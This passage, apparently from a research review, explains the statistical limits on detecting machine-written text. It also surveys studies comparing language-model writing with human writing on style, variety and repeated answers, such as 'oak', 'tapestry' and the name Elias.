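Even weak correlation between features makes detection harder if all the features share it. Suppose each pair of features has a correlation of 0.1, and the offset raises every feature. The AUROC falls to 0.74, and no number of extra features of the same kind would raise it above 0.75. The detector can't easily distinguish the model from a person whose features all happen to be somewhat high.

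Correlation can also help a detector. If the same offset raises half of the features and lowers the other half, the AUROC is about 0.99, slightly higher than with independent features. These features tend to rise and fall together in human writing, so a text that breaks the pattern stands out. For example, a text with long words and very short sentences might stand out.

Daniels's data illustrate how much correlation matters. Given how many men were average on each measurement, if the measurements had been independent, about six men would have been average on the first five and almost certainly none on the first nine. The actual numbers were 28 and two, because men who were average on one measurement were more likely to be average on others.

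For the Federalist papers, Mosteller and Wallace estimated that allowing for correlation would reduce the logarithm of the odds by only about 9%. They had chosen words that depended little on the topic, and Hamilton and Madison both wrote political essays. Correlations would probably be stronger in a collection that mixed essays, stories and emails, because genre affects many features at once.

### The limit on detection

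The overlap between two sources limits how well any set of features can tell them apart. Total variation distance (TV) measures how little they overlap. It is half the sum, over all possible texts, of the absolute difference between each text's probabilities under the two sources. It is 0 when the sources are identical and 1 when no text could come from both.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used TV to derive a limit on every possible detector. At any threshold, the share of model texts that a detector flags can exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most TV. Applying this at all thresholds gives

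AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of model and human texts is 0.1, no detector can have an AUROC above about 0.6. If the TV is 0.5, the limit is 0.875. For a detector to flag 90% of model texts but only 1% of human ones, the TV must be at least 0.89.

The bound applies to whatever the detector measures. In the offset example, the total variation distance is 0.12 for one feature and 0.87 for all 100 together, so two sources can be almost identical on each feature and still differ greatly overall.

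Sadasivan and colleagues argue that detection will become harder because better models will write more like people. Their evidence comes from small networks trained on artificial three-token sequences and from four sizes of GPT-2. In both cases, larger models had a smaller total variation distance (TV) from their target. For GPT-2, they couldn't estimate the TV between sequences of actual tokens, so they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups. Grouping tokens can't increase the TV, but it can hide differences, so the true distances may be much larger.

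These experiments also tested only models trained to imitate their data, but better preference tuning could move a model further from human text. That would be consistent with the large gap Anand and colleagues found between how often Pangram flags text from base models and from post-trained models.

### Longer texts and more of them

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) reply in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that detection is still possible when the total variation distance (TV) for one text is small, if the detector can examine several texts. They show that as long as the two sources differ at all, the TV between collections of n independent texts approaches 1 exponentially as n grows. They estimate that detection needs on the order of 1/TV² texts, so halving the TV for one text quadruples the number needed. Some pairs of sources need far fewer. For example, if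 only the model ever writes a certain phrase, a single text containing it is enough to identify the model as the source.

Suppose the TV for one text is 0.1 and the detector's scores follow bell curves with equal spread. The AUROC is then 0.57 for one text, 0.81 for 25 and 0.96 for 100. The limit that Sadasivan and colleagues derived still holds when TV refers to the whole collection rather than to one text, so the two papers don't contradict each other.

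Longer passages help for a similar reason, because they give a better estimate of the author's habits. If Hamilton's uses of "upon" were scattered at random, 41% of his 300-word passages would have none, even though it is his most distinctive word. In experiments by Chakraborty and colleagues, the AUROC of ready-made detectors rose from around 0.5 to 0.9 as the text got longer.

They also report that a simple classifier improved from 0.73 to 0.97 when it received two texts from the same source instead of one. If the classifier's scores follow a bell curve, a second independent text should raise 0.73 only to about 0.81. The rest of the improvement probably has another cause, such as the same passages appearing in both training and test pairs.

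The weakest assumption in this argument is that the samples are independent. Sentences in one document share a topic and an author, so each adds less new information than a sentence from elsewhere. Chakraborty and colleagues also give a version of their result for dependent samples, which requires more samples. Schnell notes that extra text can never make the best possible detector worse, but that its errors may not shrink to zero without further assumptions about how the sources differ.

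Chakraborty and colleagues' main example is a social media account whose many posts may come from a person or a bot. But a hundred posts by one person sample that person's habits, not human writing in general. More posts measure those habits more precisely but don't make them more typical of people. If somebody happened to write exactly as the model does, no number of posts would tell the two apart. Schnell similarly points out that there is no single distribution of human writing, and a detector for general use has to work for schoolchildren, novelists and scientists writing in a second language.

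### Burrows's Delta

Researchers used statistics to identify authors long before language models existed. Stylometry, the quantitative study of literary style, relies on authors writing in relatively consistent ways, according to a Programming Historian tutorial (2018). One of its standard tools is Delta, which the literary scholar John Burrows introduced in 2002.

Delta uses the most frequent words in a collection, which are mostly function words such as "the", "of" and "to". According to *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry* (2026), these words are chosen because they occur everywhere, depend little on topic, and are hard for writers to control consistently. Delta converts each word's rate in a text to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the collection's mean. The distance between two texts is the average absolute difference between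 their z-scores, and the most likely author is the candidate with the smallest distance.

Suppose an anonymous text has z-scores of 0.5, −1.0 and 0.8 for three words. One candidate's scores are 0.7, −0.6 and 0.2, so the differences are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and Delta, their mean, is 0.4. Another candidate's scores are −0.5, 0.2 and 1.1, which gives a Delta of 0.83. The first candidate is the better match. Real analyses use many more words.

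In *A Mathematical Explanation of Burrows's Delta*, Stein and Argamon show that this procedure amounts to ranking the candidates by probability. The procedure treats each candidate's known text as the centre of that author's writing and assumes that the use of one word is unrelated to the use of any other. They point out that the second assumption is false, though it may be a reasonable approximation, and propose a version that accounts for correlations between words. They also advise comparing only texts of the same type.

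Delta measures the distance between texts but not how much each author varies, so it distinguishes authors by their offsets from one another. It would work poorly for a perfectly average writer. If z-scores are independent and normally distributed, two unrelated human texts have an average Delta of 1.13, but a text exactly at the centroid is on average only 0.80 from a human text. Delta could therefore misattribute many people's writing to the average writer. A detector that also measured spread would easily identify the average writer.

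*Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) still uses Delta as one of its two main tests, but the method isn't infallible. *Does Burrows' Delta really confirm that Rowling and Galbraith are the same* (2024) tried it on a case where the answer was already known, the crime novels J. K. Rowling writes as Robert Galbraith. Some forms of Delta worked, and others gave uncertain results.

With enough text and suitable comparisons, stylometry can often identify an author who writes consistently. Hamilton's frequent use of "upon", for example, helps distinguish his writing, but it doesn't show that he wrote like the average of everything he had read. A language model that writes millions of texts with the same habits should also be recognisable, wherever those habits came from. A detector's success therefore can't show that a model averages its training data.

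## How model text compares with human text in large collections

Researchers compare collections of model and human writing to measure the average of model text directly. The better studies match the collections by having models write on the same topics as the human authors or continue the same passages. In most of these studies, assistants' texts vary less than human texts, and their averages differ from the human averages on many features. Base models' texts are much closer to the human averages, at least when the models continue a human text.

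### How much texts differ from each other

To demonstrate a tool for measuring variety, *emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan and colleagues, 2026) compared 826 human essays with 826 essays by language models, with one essay per question in each group. The model essays varied much less in style than the human essays, but almost as much in meaning. With a style embedding, the mean distance between two essays was 0.348 for the human group and 0.089 for the models. With a semantic embedding, which tracks meaning, it was 0.825 and 0.824. Vendi scores, another measure of variety, showed the same pattern, at 3.3 and 1.57 for style and 89.0 and 83.8 for meaning.

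Every essay in a group answers a different question, so most of the variety in meaning comes from the questions. The semantic result therefore doesn't show that models have as many ideas as people. Both groups covered the same questions, so topic can't explain the gap in style. Some of that gap might come from authorship, since presumably many people wrote the human essays and only a few models wrote the rest.

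If half of the variance in human style comes from differences between authors and half from differences among each author's essays, then one person's essays have half the variance of the whole group, or about 0.7 times its standard deviation. Assuming that the tool uses cosine distances, which behave like variances, differences between authors would have to make up about three quarters of the human variance to explain the whole gap that Su and colleagues found. That share seems high but not impossible.

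Ju, Blix and Williams (2025), in *Domain Regeneration*, used far larger collections: millions of Wikipedia articles, more than half a million news stories, and answers from Explain Like I'm Five (ELI5), an online forum for simple explanations. They gave assistants from the Llama and Mistral families the first 256 words of each Wikipedia article, or the first 180 words of each news story, and asked for a full article. For ELI5, they gave only the thread's title.

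They scored whole texts on the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which uses sentence and word length to estimate the school grade a reader needs. They scored single sentences on four measures of grammatical structure, such as how deeply phrases are nested. In 14 of the 15 combinations of measure and collection, Llama's scores had a smaller standard deviation than the human scores. In 12 combinations, the human scores had a long tail of unusually complex texts or sentences, and in nine of those Llama's tail was shorter.

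The reading grades for news and Wikipedia show how differently the mean and the spread can behave.

| Source | Mean grade | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, human | 12.6 | 11.8 | 8.2 |
| News, Llama 2 70B | 12.7 | 12.8 | 2.1 |
| News, Llama 3.3 70B | 13.8 | 13.8 | 3.2 |
| Wikipedia, human | 10.8 | 10.7 | 2.7 |
| Wikipedia, Llama 2 70B | 12.4 | 12.3 | 2.1 |

Llama 2's news stories have nearly the same mean score as the human stories and a quarter of the spread, which looks like literal averaging. But the human standard deviation, 8.2 grades, is suspiciously large. Ju and colleagues calculated these scores without first removing fragments and sentences of more than 500 words, and a few sentences that long could greatly inflate the standard deviation.

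The reduction for Wikipedia is smaller, and length may account for part of it. Llama 2's articles averaged 821 words and the human ones 442. The grade depends on averages over an article's sentences and words, so it tends to vary less among longer articles. Llama 2's spread was also smaller in 11 of 12 cases for single sentences, which article length can't explain in the same way. Those results could mean that the articles resembled each other more, or that the sentences within each article were more uniform.

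Li and colleagues measured variation between whole stories. After the last training stage, simple features such as comma rate and mean word length had 0.73 times as much variance in the model stories as in the human stories. Six of the seven features they measured varied less than in the human stories.

Model text doesn't always vary less than human text, though. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) had seven open assistants write texts in five genres and measured 67 grammatical and lexical features that the linguist Douglas Biber compiled in 1988. They put the features on a common scale and added up their variances. The models mostly varied less than people in academic introductions, how-to articles, stories and news, although two models were within the human range for academic introductions. In spoken conversation, the models varied more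 than people. Nieth and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 with no cutoff, so sampling settings can't have caused the lower variation in the other four genres.

### Repeated phrases

*Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* looks for sameness in wording by comparing about eight million tokens of text from various models with the same amount of human text. The human collection has 122,758 distinct words, and the model collection has 46,260. Four-word sequences also repeat more often in the model collection, where the number of distinct sequences is 69% of the total, compared with 89% in the human collection.

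The study also compares *The Inner Life of an AI*, a memoir that a human editor assembled from ChatGPT's output, with an excerpt of similar length from the American historian's memoir *The Education of Henry Adams*. ChatGPT's book contains "as an AI" 110 times and "I began to" more than 50 times. The most frequent three-word phrase in the Adams excerpt, "he could not", occurs 22 times. Adams hardly ever repeats a four-word sequence. Of the 27,467 in his excerpt, 27,167 (99%) are distinct, compared with 20,082 of 26,569 (76%) in ChatGPT's book.

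This evidence is weaker than it appears from the numbers. Two books can't represent all human and model writing, and these two appeared more than a century apart. In the larger collections, the human texts didn't answer the same prompts as the models' texts. Several answers to one prompt will share phrases because they share a topic, whatever their style. The counts also combine spread and offset, because a collection has fewer distinct phrases if its texts are all alike or if each text overuses the same few phrases.

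### What assistants overuse

The best-known measurements of offset come from Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*. They started with 12,000 human texts in six categories: academic writing, news, fiction, speech, blogs, and film and television scripts. From each text they took two consecutive passages of about 500 words. They gave the first passage to each model, asked for 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction, and compared the result with the second passage. They tested six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and the base and assistant versions of Llama 3 in two sizes. After they removed refusals and unusable answers, 8,290 human texts had a continuation from every model.

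GPT-4o used present participial clauses 5.3 times as often as the human writers did. One of its sentences has two: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." It used nominalisations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development", 2.1 times as often. It used what the study calls "that" clauses as subjects 2.6 times as often, and phrases joined by words like "and" 1.9 times as often. It used passives that leave out who did the action about half as often as the human writers did.

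These gaps are spread across many texts. For participial clauses, the average difference in rate between GPT-4o's passage and the paired human passage was 1.38 times the standard deviation of those differences. If the differences follow a bell curve, GPT-4o's passage had the higher rate in about 92% of the pairs.

The rates of some words differed from human usage much more than the rate of any grammatical construction did. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did and "tapestry" 155 times as often, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its passages. It used some obscenities less than a hundredth as often as people did. Reinhart and colleagues point out that many of the overused words would be unremarkable in fiction. They stand out because GPT-4o also uses them in news stories and academic papers.

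Like "delve", "tapestry" is too rare in human writing for averaging or a preference for the likeliest word to explain such heavy use.

The base versions of Llama 3 used most features at close to human rates. The base and assistant versions also overused different words. The smaller base model used "Deborah" 52 times as often as people did, largely because one document repeated the name 308 times. The smaller assistant version used "unease" 101 times as often as people did and "palpable" 48 times as often. Both versions started from the same pretraining data, so that data alone can't explain the assistant's vocabulary, and post-training is the likely cause.

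The larger models were no closer to human style. Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o generally had the same habits as their smaller counterparts. The two families differ from human writing in some of the same ways, but each also has its own habits. The GPT-4o models used softening words such as "barely" and "nearly" more than people did, while every version of Llama 3 used them less.

### Measuring the shift against human variation

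*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* includes a comparison with human variation in its scores. Like Reinhart and colleagues, it gives models the first 500 words of human texts to continue, but it takes the texts from a collection of contemporary British English. It covers 16 models, including GPT-4.5, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3.

The benchmark uses six dimensions that Biber derived from features that tend to rise and fall together. The first runs from involved prose, as in conversation, to informational prose. The third runs from references that depend on the situation, such as "here" and "yesterday", to explicit ones. For each dimension, the benchmark calculates

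score = mean of (second human part − model's continuation) ÷ standard error of (second human part − first human part)

The overall distance is the square root of the sum of the six squared scores. Dividing by the standard error is useful because human texts vary much less from one part to the next on some dimensions than on others, so the same raw shift can be large on one dimension and ordinary on another.

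The standard error measures uncertainty in the mean, not how much individual texts vary, and it shrinks as the collection grows. With 400 texts, it is a twentieth of the standard deviation, so a score of 20 means a shift of one standard deviation. With 1,600 texts, the same shift would score 40. The scores are therefore good for comparing models on one collection but less reliable for comparisons across collections.

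Most models shifted towards informational prose, explicit reference and less abstract language, but their writing was about as narrative as the human texts. The base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to the human texts overall. It differed from the human continuations about as much as the two parts of the human texts differed from each other. Given a passage from a memoir about hope, Llama continued in a plain, reflective tone, while GPT-4.5 used many adjectives, calling hope "brave, grounding, life-giving".

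The shifts were much larger in Czech. Claude 3 Opus, the best model in Czech, had a distance of almost 40, which even the worst models in English barely exceeded. Models are trained on far less Czech than English, which may explain the gap, but some of it could come from the number of texts in each collection.

Temperature had no systematic effect on the benchmark's results. Most models had similar averages at 0 and 1, so sharpening during sampling can't be the main reason their text differs from human text. The clearest exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo in a mode that only continues text, which imitated the English originals very well at a temperature of 1 but ranked second to last at 0. Post-training may have already concentrated the other assistants' probabilities on so few words that lowering the temperature changed little.

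All the benchmark's scores are averages, so a model could get a perfect result while writing texts that are far too similar to one another.

### What the comparison depends on

A model given 500 words of a human text to continue can copy their style. Nieth and colleagues argue that this task mainly tests what the model learned in pretraining. They instead described the situation, such as the topic of a conversation and the speakers' ages and occupations, and left the model to work out a suitable style. All the human texts predated the release of ChatGPT.

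They measured the distance between collections with maximum mean discrepancy, the measure that Li and colleagues used for fiction. Two human samples of 600 texts almost always had a squared distance below about 0.0025. Every model's texts were further than that from the human texts in every genre, and many times further in conversation. Including up to three human examples in the prompt brought some models closer, but none reached the human range.

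This design avoids revealing the human style to the model, but it excludes base models, which tend not to follow instructions. The evidence that base models are close to the human centre therefore comes from continuation tasks, which suit them best. Comparing them with assistants is still informative, because the assistants in those studies saw the same human passages and were also explicitly told to match the style.

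Instructions can change the result considerably. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was given the long instruction that OpenAI used in ChatGPT instead of the benchmark's one-line instruction, its style resembled GPT-4's more than that of its own output under the one-line instruction. The results were more stable when Nieth and colleagues reworded their conversation prompt in four ways. The distances changed, but the ranking of the models hardly did. Those versions differed mainly in tone, order and phrasing, so they were a milder test than a new description of the assistant's role.

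A 2026 review by Toney and colleagues covered 17 comparisons of human and model text. According to *llm style*, a page of research notes by Alex Reinhart, the review found that most of them hadn't tried different prompts and that too few had compared several models.

Results also vary by genre. Among the seven models Nieth and colleagues studied, the Qwen models were closest to human conversation, stories and news, while Apertus 70B was closest to human academic introductions and how-to articles. An average over all five genres would hide this difference. In the benchmark, the chat version of GPT-3.5 Turbo differed from the text-continuing version mainly in fiction, and little in press and academic texts.

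Even texts in the same genre may be at different stages of writing. David West Brown, one of Reinhart's co-authors, says in an interview with Johndrow in *Is It Human, or Is It AI?* that people rewrite a text many times, while these studies ask a model for a single attempt. Published articles have usually gone through an editor too. Some of the measured differences may therefore be between a draft and a finished text, though this can't explain why base models, which also write in one attempt, are closer to human style.

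Comparing one model with many authors affects offset as well as spread. Nieth and colleagues calculated their human baseline by comparing two samples that each mix many authors, which brings the samples' averages close together. If one person had written all 600 texts in a sample, that sample would probably fall outside the baseline too, just as Hamilton's use of "upon" would set him apart from other political writers. A distance above the baseline therefore shows that a model writes differently from a mix of many authors, as any individual does.

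The direction of the offset is better evidence that assistants differ from individual people. Assistants from different companies mostly lean towards the same informational, noun-heavy prose. A group of human authors would be unlikely to lean in one direction, because they should depart from the average in different ways.

### Newer models

Most of the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) tested nine newer assistants, including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, along with five small open models. They examined chats, coding sessions and essays, and counted features that make text harder to read. The essays have the best human comparison because the models and students answered the same seven school assignments. Each model wrote ten answers to each assignment,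 and the human collection contains 2,934 highly rated student essays. The comparisons are looser for chat, where the human text is film and television subtitles, and for coding, where it is posts from a question-and-answer site.

All nine newer assistants used more unusual word pairs than people did, including pairs that never occur in the human reference texts. They also more often gave an inanimate subject a verb that normally needs a living one, as in "The whole conversation is eating its own tail." A preference for the most predictable wording would have made both less common. The small Llama models and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Olmo were closest to the student essays on both measures.

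Clark and colleagues also machine-translated the models' sentences into Japanese and back, which keeps most of the meaning but changes the wording. The unusual word pairs became less common, so the models could have expressed much the same content in more ordinary language. This is weaker evidence than the comparison with students, because machine translation tends to replace unusual wording no matter who wrote it.

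An offset can shrink or change from one release to the next. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features, and the difference was statistically clear in eight. In a study of emotional language described in Reinhart's notes, GPT-4o expressed much more approval and admiration than human writers, while GPT-5's emotions were flatter. The figure of 155 for "tapestry" therefore applies to GPT-4o, and newer assistants may overuse other words.

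### Is there a common centre?

In the genres that these studies matched, the average of assistants' text differs from the average of human text. The two can match on a single feature, as with Llama 2's reading grade for news, but they differ when researchers measure many features. One could still defend the popular claim by arguing that models return to the average of all their training data, across genres. If so, their text would be more complex than human text in simple genres and simpler in complex ones.

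Ju and colleagues found the reverse. For Wikipedia and news, Llama's mean complexity was above the human mean in seven of ten comparisons. For ELI5, which is simpler, it was about the same as the human mean or lower in four of five. They conclude that models do distinguish between genres and tend to exaggerate them. Their prompts may have contributed to this, because they told the models to write a well-structured article in Wikipedia style or to reply as if explaining something to a five-year-old, and a person given those instructions might exaggerate too.

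The results from Nieth and colleagues are more mixed. Assistants used more nominalisations than people in every genre, except in the Qwen models' stories. This was true even in academic introductions, where people already use many and a move towards the overall average would have lowered the rate. Their use of other nouns does fit a common middle, since they used more than people in conversation, stories and how-to articles, and fewer in academic writing. Most models also made academic introductions more narrative than the human ones. Assistants move towards a middle style on some features, but on others they move further from it or shift the same way in every genre, so their overall style isn't an average of the genres they learned from.

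## What repeated answers to one prompt show

When every text in a collection answers a different prompt, much of the variety comes from the prompts. Researchers can remove that source by asking one open question many times and measuring how similar the answers are. Asking one model repeatedly shows how much its own answers vary, and asking many models shows whether they make the same choices. For one-word answers, researchers can count exact matches. For longer answers, they usually calculate the embedding similarity of every pair and take the mean.

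Answers to the same question always have something in common, so a similarity score means little without a comparison. Two metaphors about time, for example, will both mention time, whoever wrote them. The dispute over the best-known result of this kind is mainly about which comparison to use.

### The Artificial Hivemind

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, selected 100 open-ended queries from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. One asks for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, and another for a short description of some iPhone cases. The researchers collected 50 answers to each query from each of 25 models, using a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9.

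Jiang and colleagues calculated the mean similarity of the 50 answers each model gave to each query. It was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with means between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. Random pairs of answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. The researchers also tried a temperature of 2 with min-p sampling, which drops any token less than a tenth as likely as the top one. Even then, 61.2% of pairs of answers to the same query scored above 0.8.

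Some answers shared whole phrases. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both used "Elevate your iPhone with our" in their descriptions. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models gave exactly the same motto. For each query, Jiang and colleagues picked out the 50 most similar answers among all 1,250, and these came from about eight models on average. If each model had a distinct way of answering, all 50 would come from one model.

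Jiang and colleagues' main example is a request for a metaphor about time. They describe the answers as forming two clusters on a two-dimensional map, a larger one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people rate each of several hundred answers. Reward models' scores correlated less strongly with the average human rating among answers that people considered about equally good. Some of that drop is expected, because correlations usually weaken when the ratings cover a narrower range. If reward models favour one of several equally good answers, preference tuning could greatly amplify the difference, but the researchers didn't test whether this causes the repetition.

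### How alike should the answers be?

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that random pairs are too easy a comparison. The two answers in a random pair usually respond to different queries, so they differ in topic and format. Any sensible answers to the same query, including human ones, would score higher.

Schaeffer and colleagues propose comparing answers to the same query that express different ideas, such as one that calls time a river and one that calls it a thief. They tested this on answers from 43 of Jiang and colleagues' models. For 15 queries, they had Claude Fable 5 sort the answers by main idea, and for 50 queries they used a clustering method. The median similarity between answers with different ideas was 0.70 when Claude sorted them and 0.72 with clustering. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above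 0.8.

The 61.2% that Jiang and colleagues reported is two to three times as high, so many of the models' answers probably repeat an idea. But people would sometimes think of the same metaphor too, so the gap doesn't show that models repeat themselves more than people do.

Very different sets of answers can also have the same mean similarity of 0.8. Suppose pairs with the same idea score 0.85 and pairs with different ideas score 0.70. If 80% of the answers use one idea and the rest each use a different one, 64% of pairs share an idea and the mean is about 0.80. A set in which no two answers share an idea could have the same mean if the answers shared enough wording.

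To examine the metaphors themselves, Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time and 11 other topics, 50 times per topic. A two-dimensional map like the original captured only 25% to 41% of the variation, and every clustering method found more than two clusters. Time was also an unusually favourable example, because individual models varied less on it than on any other topic.

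However, Claude Fable 5's labels show that 80.5% of the 750 new answers about time compare it to a river. The share is 90.2% in the 43 models' original answers. The weaver metaphor, which was supposed to form the second cluster, appears in 13.6% of the new answers and 3.3% of the original ones. Some answers use several metaphors, so the shares can add up to more than 100%. One dominant metaphor and many rare ones describe the answers better than two clusters do, but this hardly makes the models look more varied.

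It is still unclear whether people would give more varied answers. The comparison of time to a river goes back at least to Heraclitus, and a model that had learned human habits faithfully might use it often. Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid participants but left the pilot out because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

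The finding about eight models also lacks a human comparison. If the models' answers were completely mixed, a random 50 would come from about 22 models. Eight is closer to one than to 22, but nobody knows what the number would be for 25 human writers with 50 answers each.

The two papers also disagree about the remedy. Jiang and colleagues conclude from the min-p result that more general solutions have to come from training. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the failure of one sampling method is weak evidence about other remedies. They add that just rewording the prompt raises measured diversity, though they leave open whether the answers stay as good.

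### Comparing models with people

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, did collect human answers, giving three standard creativity tests to 102 people and to seven models from different companies. The tasks were to list creative uses for an object such as a fork, to write a chain of up to 20 words in which each word prompts the next, and to name ten words that are as unrelated as possible. Wenger and Kenett chose these tests because the fixed answer format leaves little room for differences in sentence style.

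They measured variability as one minus the embedding similarity, averaged over pairs of people or pairs of models.

| Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for an object | 0.738 | 0.459 |
| Uses for an object, one-word answers only | 0.850 | 0.708 |
| Chain of words | 0.835 | 0.534 |
| Unrelated words | 0.819 | 0.665 |

The models' answers were more alike than the human answers on every test, but individually they were about as original. On an automatic originality score, the models did slightly better than people on two tests and slightly worse on the word-chain test.

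Keeping only one-word uses roughly halved the gap between people and models, from 0.279 to 0.142. Format may explain part of the original gap, but one-word answers also contain less text to compare. Five Llama models were hardly more alike than the seven unrelated models, so the similarity isn't confined to one company's products. The journal version, *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (Wenger and Kenett, 2026), reaches the same conclusion.

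*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) comes closer to providing the missing comparison for metaphors. Dong and Yakura had native and non-native English speakers write metaphors on four topics, then asked three models to do the same tasks while playing each participant, based on details such as age, education and first language. They measured how similar each metaphor was to the centroid of the others on that topic, so a lower score means more variety.

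Without AI help, the native speakers' metaphors scored 0.42 and the non-native speakers' 0.40. The most varied model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored about 0.56 when writing in English, and GPT-4o mini scored about 0.70. Raising the temperature lowered the scores to about 0.50. Only GPT-4o mini at a temperature of 2 scored lower, and about one in seven of its words at that setting was gibberish.

Dong and Yakura didn't use the prompt about time, so people might still compare time to a river as often as models do. But their results make it unlikely that people's metaphors are generally as uniform as models'. Giving each model hundreds of different personas should, if anything, have made its metaphors more varied.

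### The one-word census

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) measured repetition without using embeddings. Parikh gave 105 models 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only.", and ran each prompt eight times per model. When asked for a tree, the models answered "oak" 95% of the time. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of all answers. When asked just to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time.

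When the prompt didn't ask for one word, "oak" still came first in 95% of the replies about trees, so that instruction doesn't explain the agreement. The models' second choices also largely matched. Among condiments other than ketchup, for example, 91% of the answers were "mustard".

For 20 of the categories, Parikh compared the models' answers with lists that American undergraduates had made in about 2004, counting only the first item on each list. "Oak" came first for 31% of the students. On average, the most common answer accounted for 36% of the students' answers and 69% of the models', and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. Countries were one of the two exceptions, because 66% of the students named their own.

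The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the students wrote whole lists and each model answered eight times. But the gap remains if each model gets one vote, for its most frequent answer. In the 14 categories with full human data, the top answer then gets 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the students'. The effective number of different answers is 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the students.

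Such answers can help a detector, even though "oak" is an ordinary answer. If a person and a model were equally likely to have answered, the odds would be about three to one that an answer of "oak" came from the model. The odds would be about 14 to one that any other tree came from the person, because only 5% of the models' answers were other trees. A detector could combine the evidence from many such questions, much as Mosteller and Wallace did with common words.

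Averaging could mean giving each answer as often as the students did in the census, in which case a model would say "oak" about 31% of the time. It could also mean always giving the students' most common answer, but the models' most common answer matched the students' in only five of the 14 categories with full data. The models also rarely gave some of the students' popular answers. For example, 14% of the students named "orange" as their first fruit, but only 3 of the models' 828 answers were "orange".

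General word frequency doesn't explain the models' favourites either. The favourite was the most common English word among the models' answers in only 14 of the 96 categories. If the models had chosen among those answers in proportion to word frequency, their favourites would have averaged a share of 12% instead of 63%. "Serendipity" ranks 113th in frequency among the 122 words they picked. But a word that is rare in English can still be a common answer to a particular question, so the favourites could still be the most likely answers in context. Parikh finds that base models already rank many of them highly.

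Models vary widely in how conventional their answers are. In 32% of cases, Microsoft's Phi-4 gave an answer that no other model gave, though some of its answers didn't fit the category, such as "barometer" for a type of weather. Another 27 models never gave a unique answer.

It isn't clear whether models are becoming more alike. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. On the test that asks for uses of an object, the mean distance between answers from different companies' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On Jiang and colleagues' 100 queries, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Patel and colleagues treated each list as a single text and didn't control for its length, so longer lists from newer models could explain some of the larger drop.

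In the census, newer GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models tended to give more conventional answers, while several recent Claude models gave less conventional ones. Parikh found no clear trend across all the companies when comparing models of similar size.

### Elias and the lighthouse

A story gives a model many more choices than a one-word answer does, but models keep reusing the same few elements. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four small models made by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Allen Institute for AI, using five prompts such as "Write a story." Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one of the same 11 words, 51.2% included a lighthouse and 26.5% had a character called Elias.

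These choices are far from average. "Elias" appeared about 900 times as often in the models' stories as in 2,700 contemporary novels. The 11 words were also rare in the web text used to train OLMo 3, the only one of the four model families whose training data is public. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in OLMo's post-training data, about 4%, contained any of the 11 words.

Hamilton and Mimno conclude that models don't simply mimic the dominant patterns in their training data. The evidence clearly rules out the idea that models reproduce the overall frequencies in fiction, but it is weaker against the idea that they choose the most likely response to a particular prompt. Many of the post-training stories are fan fiction, which people presumably requested in more detail. The name Elias could therefore be rare across all stories but common in those written when someone requests a story without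 giving details. Hamilton and Mimno suggest, but don't test, that alignment training makes models avoid the copyrighted characters and adult content in many of the other stories.

Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, examined names more closely. They generated 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German with 20 models, some of which were versions of the same model. Each story had to include five given objects or ideas. To measure repetition, they calculated the chance that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories have the same name:

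chance of a match = the sum of c × (c − 1) over all names ÷ (N × (N − 1))

where c is the number of characters with a given name and N is the total number of characters. With ordinary prompts, the chance averaged 7.3%, about what it would be if a model chose evenly from 14 names. A model's favourite name went to more than a fifth of its characters on average.

The favourite names mostly differ from the ones parents choose most. In English, Spanish and German, none of the five most frequent names in the stories was among the five most popular in official name records. The French lists overlapped, with Leo at the top of both, but Leo accounted for 16.6% of the characters and only 0.7% of births. Novelists don't choose names as parents do, so Hamilton and Mimno's comparison with published novels is better evidence that the names are unusual.

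Some names recur across models, but the favourites differ. In Mozo Quesada and colleagues' data, Gemma 3 27B favoured Tiber, Ministral 3 14B favoured Elias, and Qwen 3.6 35B favoured Elara. Models therefore agree less about names than about trees, and a name may help identify which model wrote a story.

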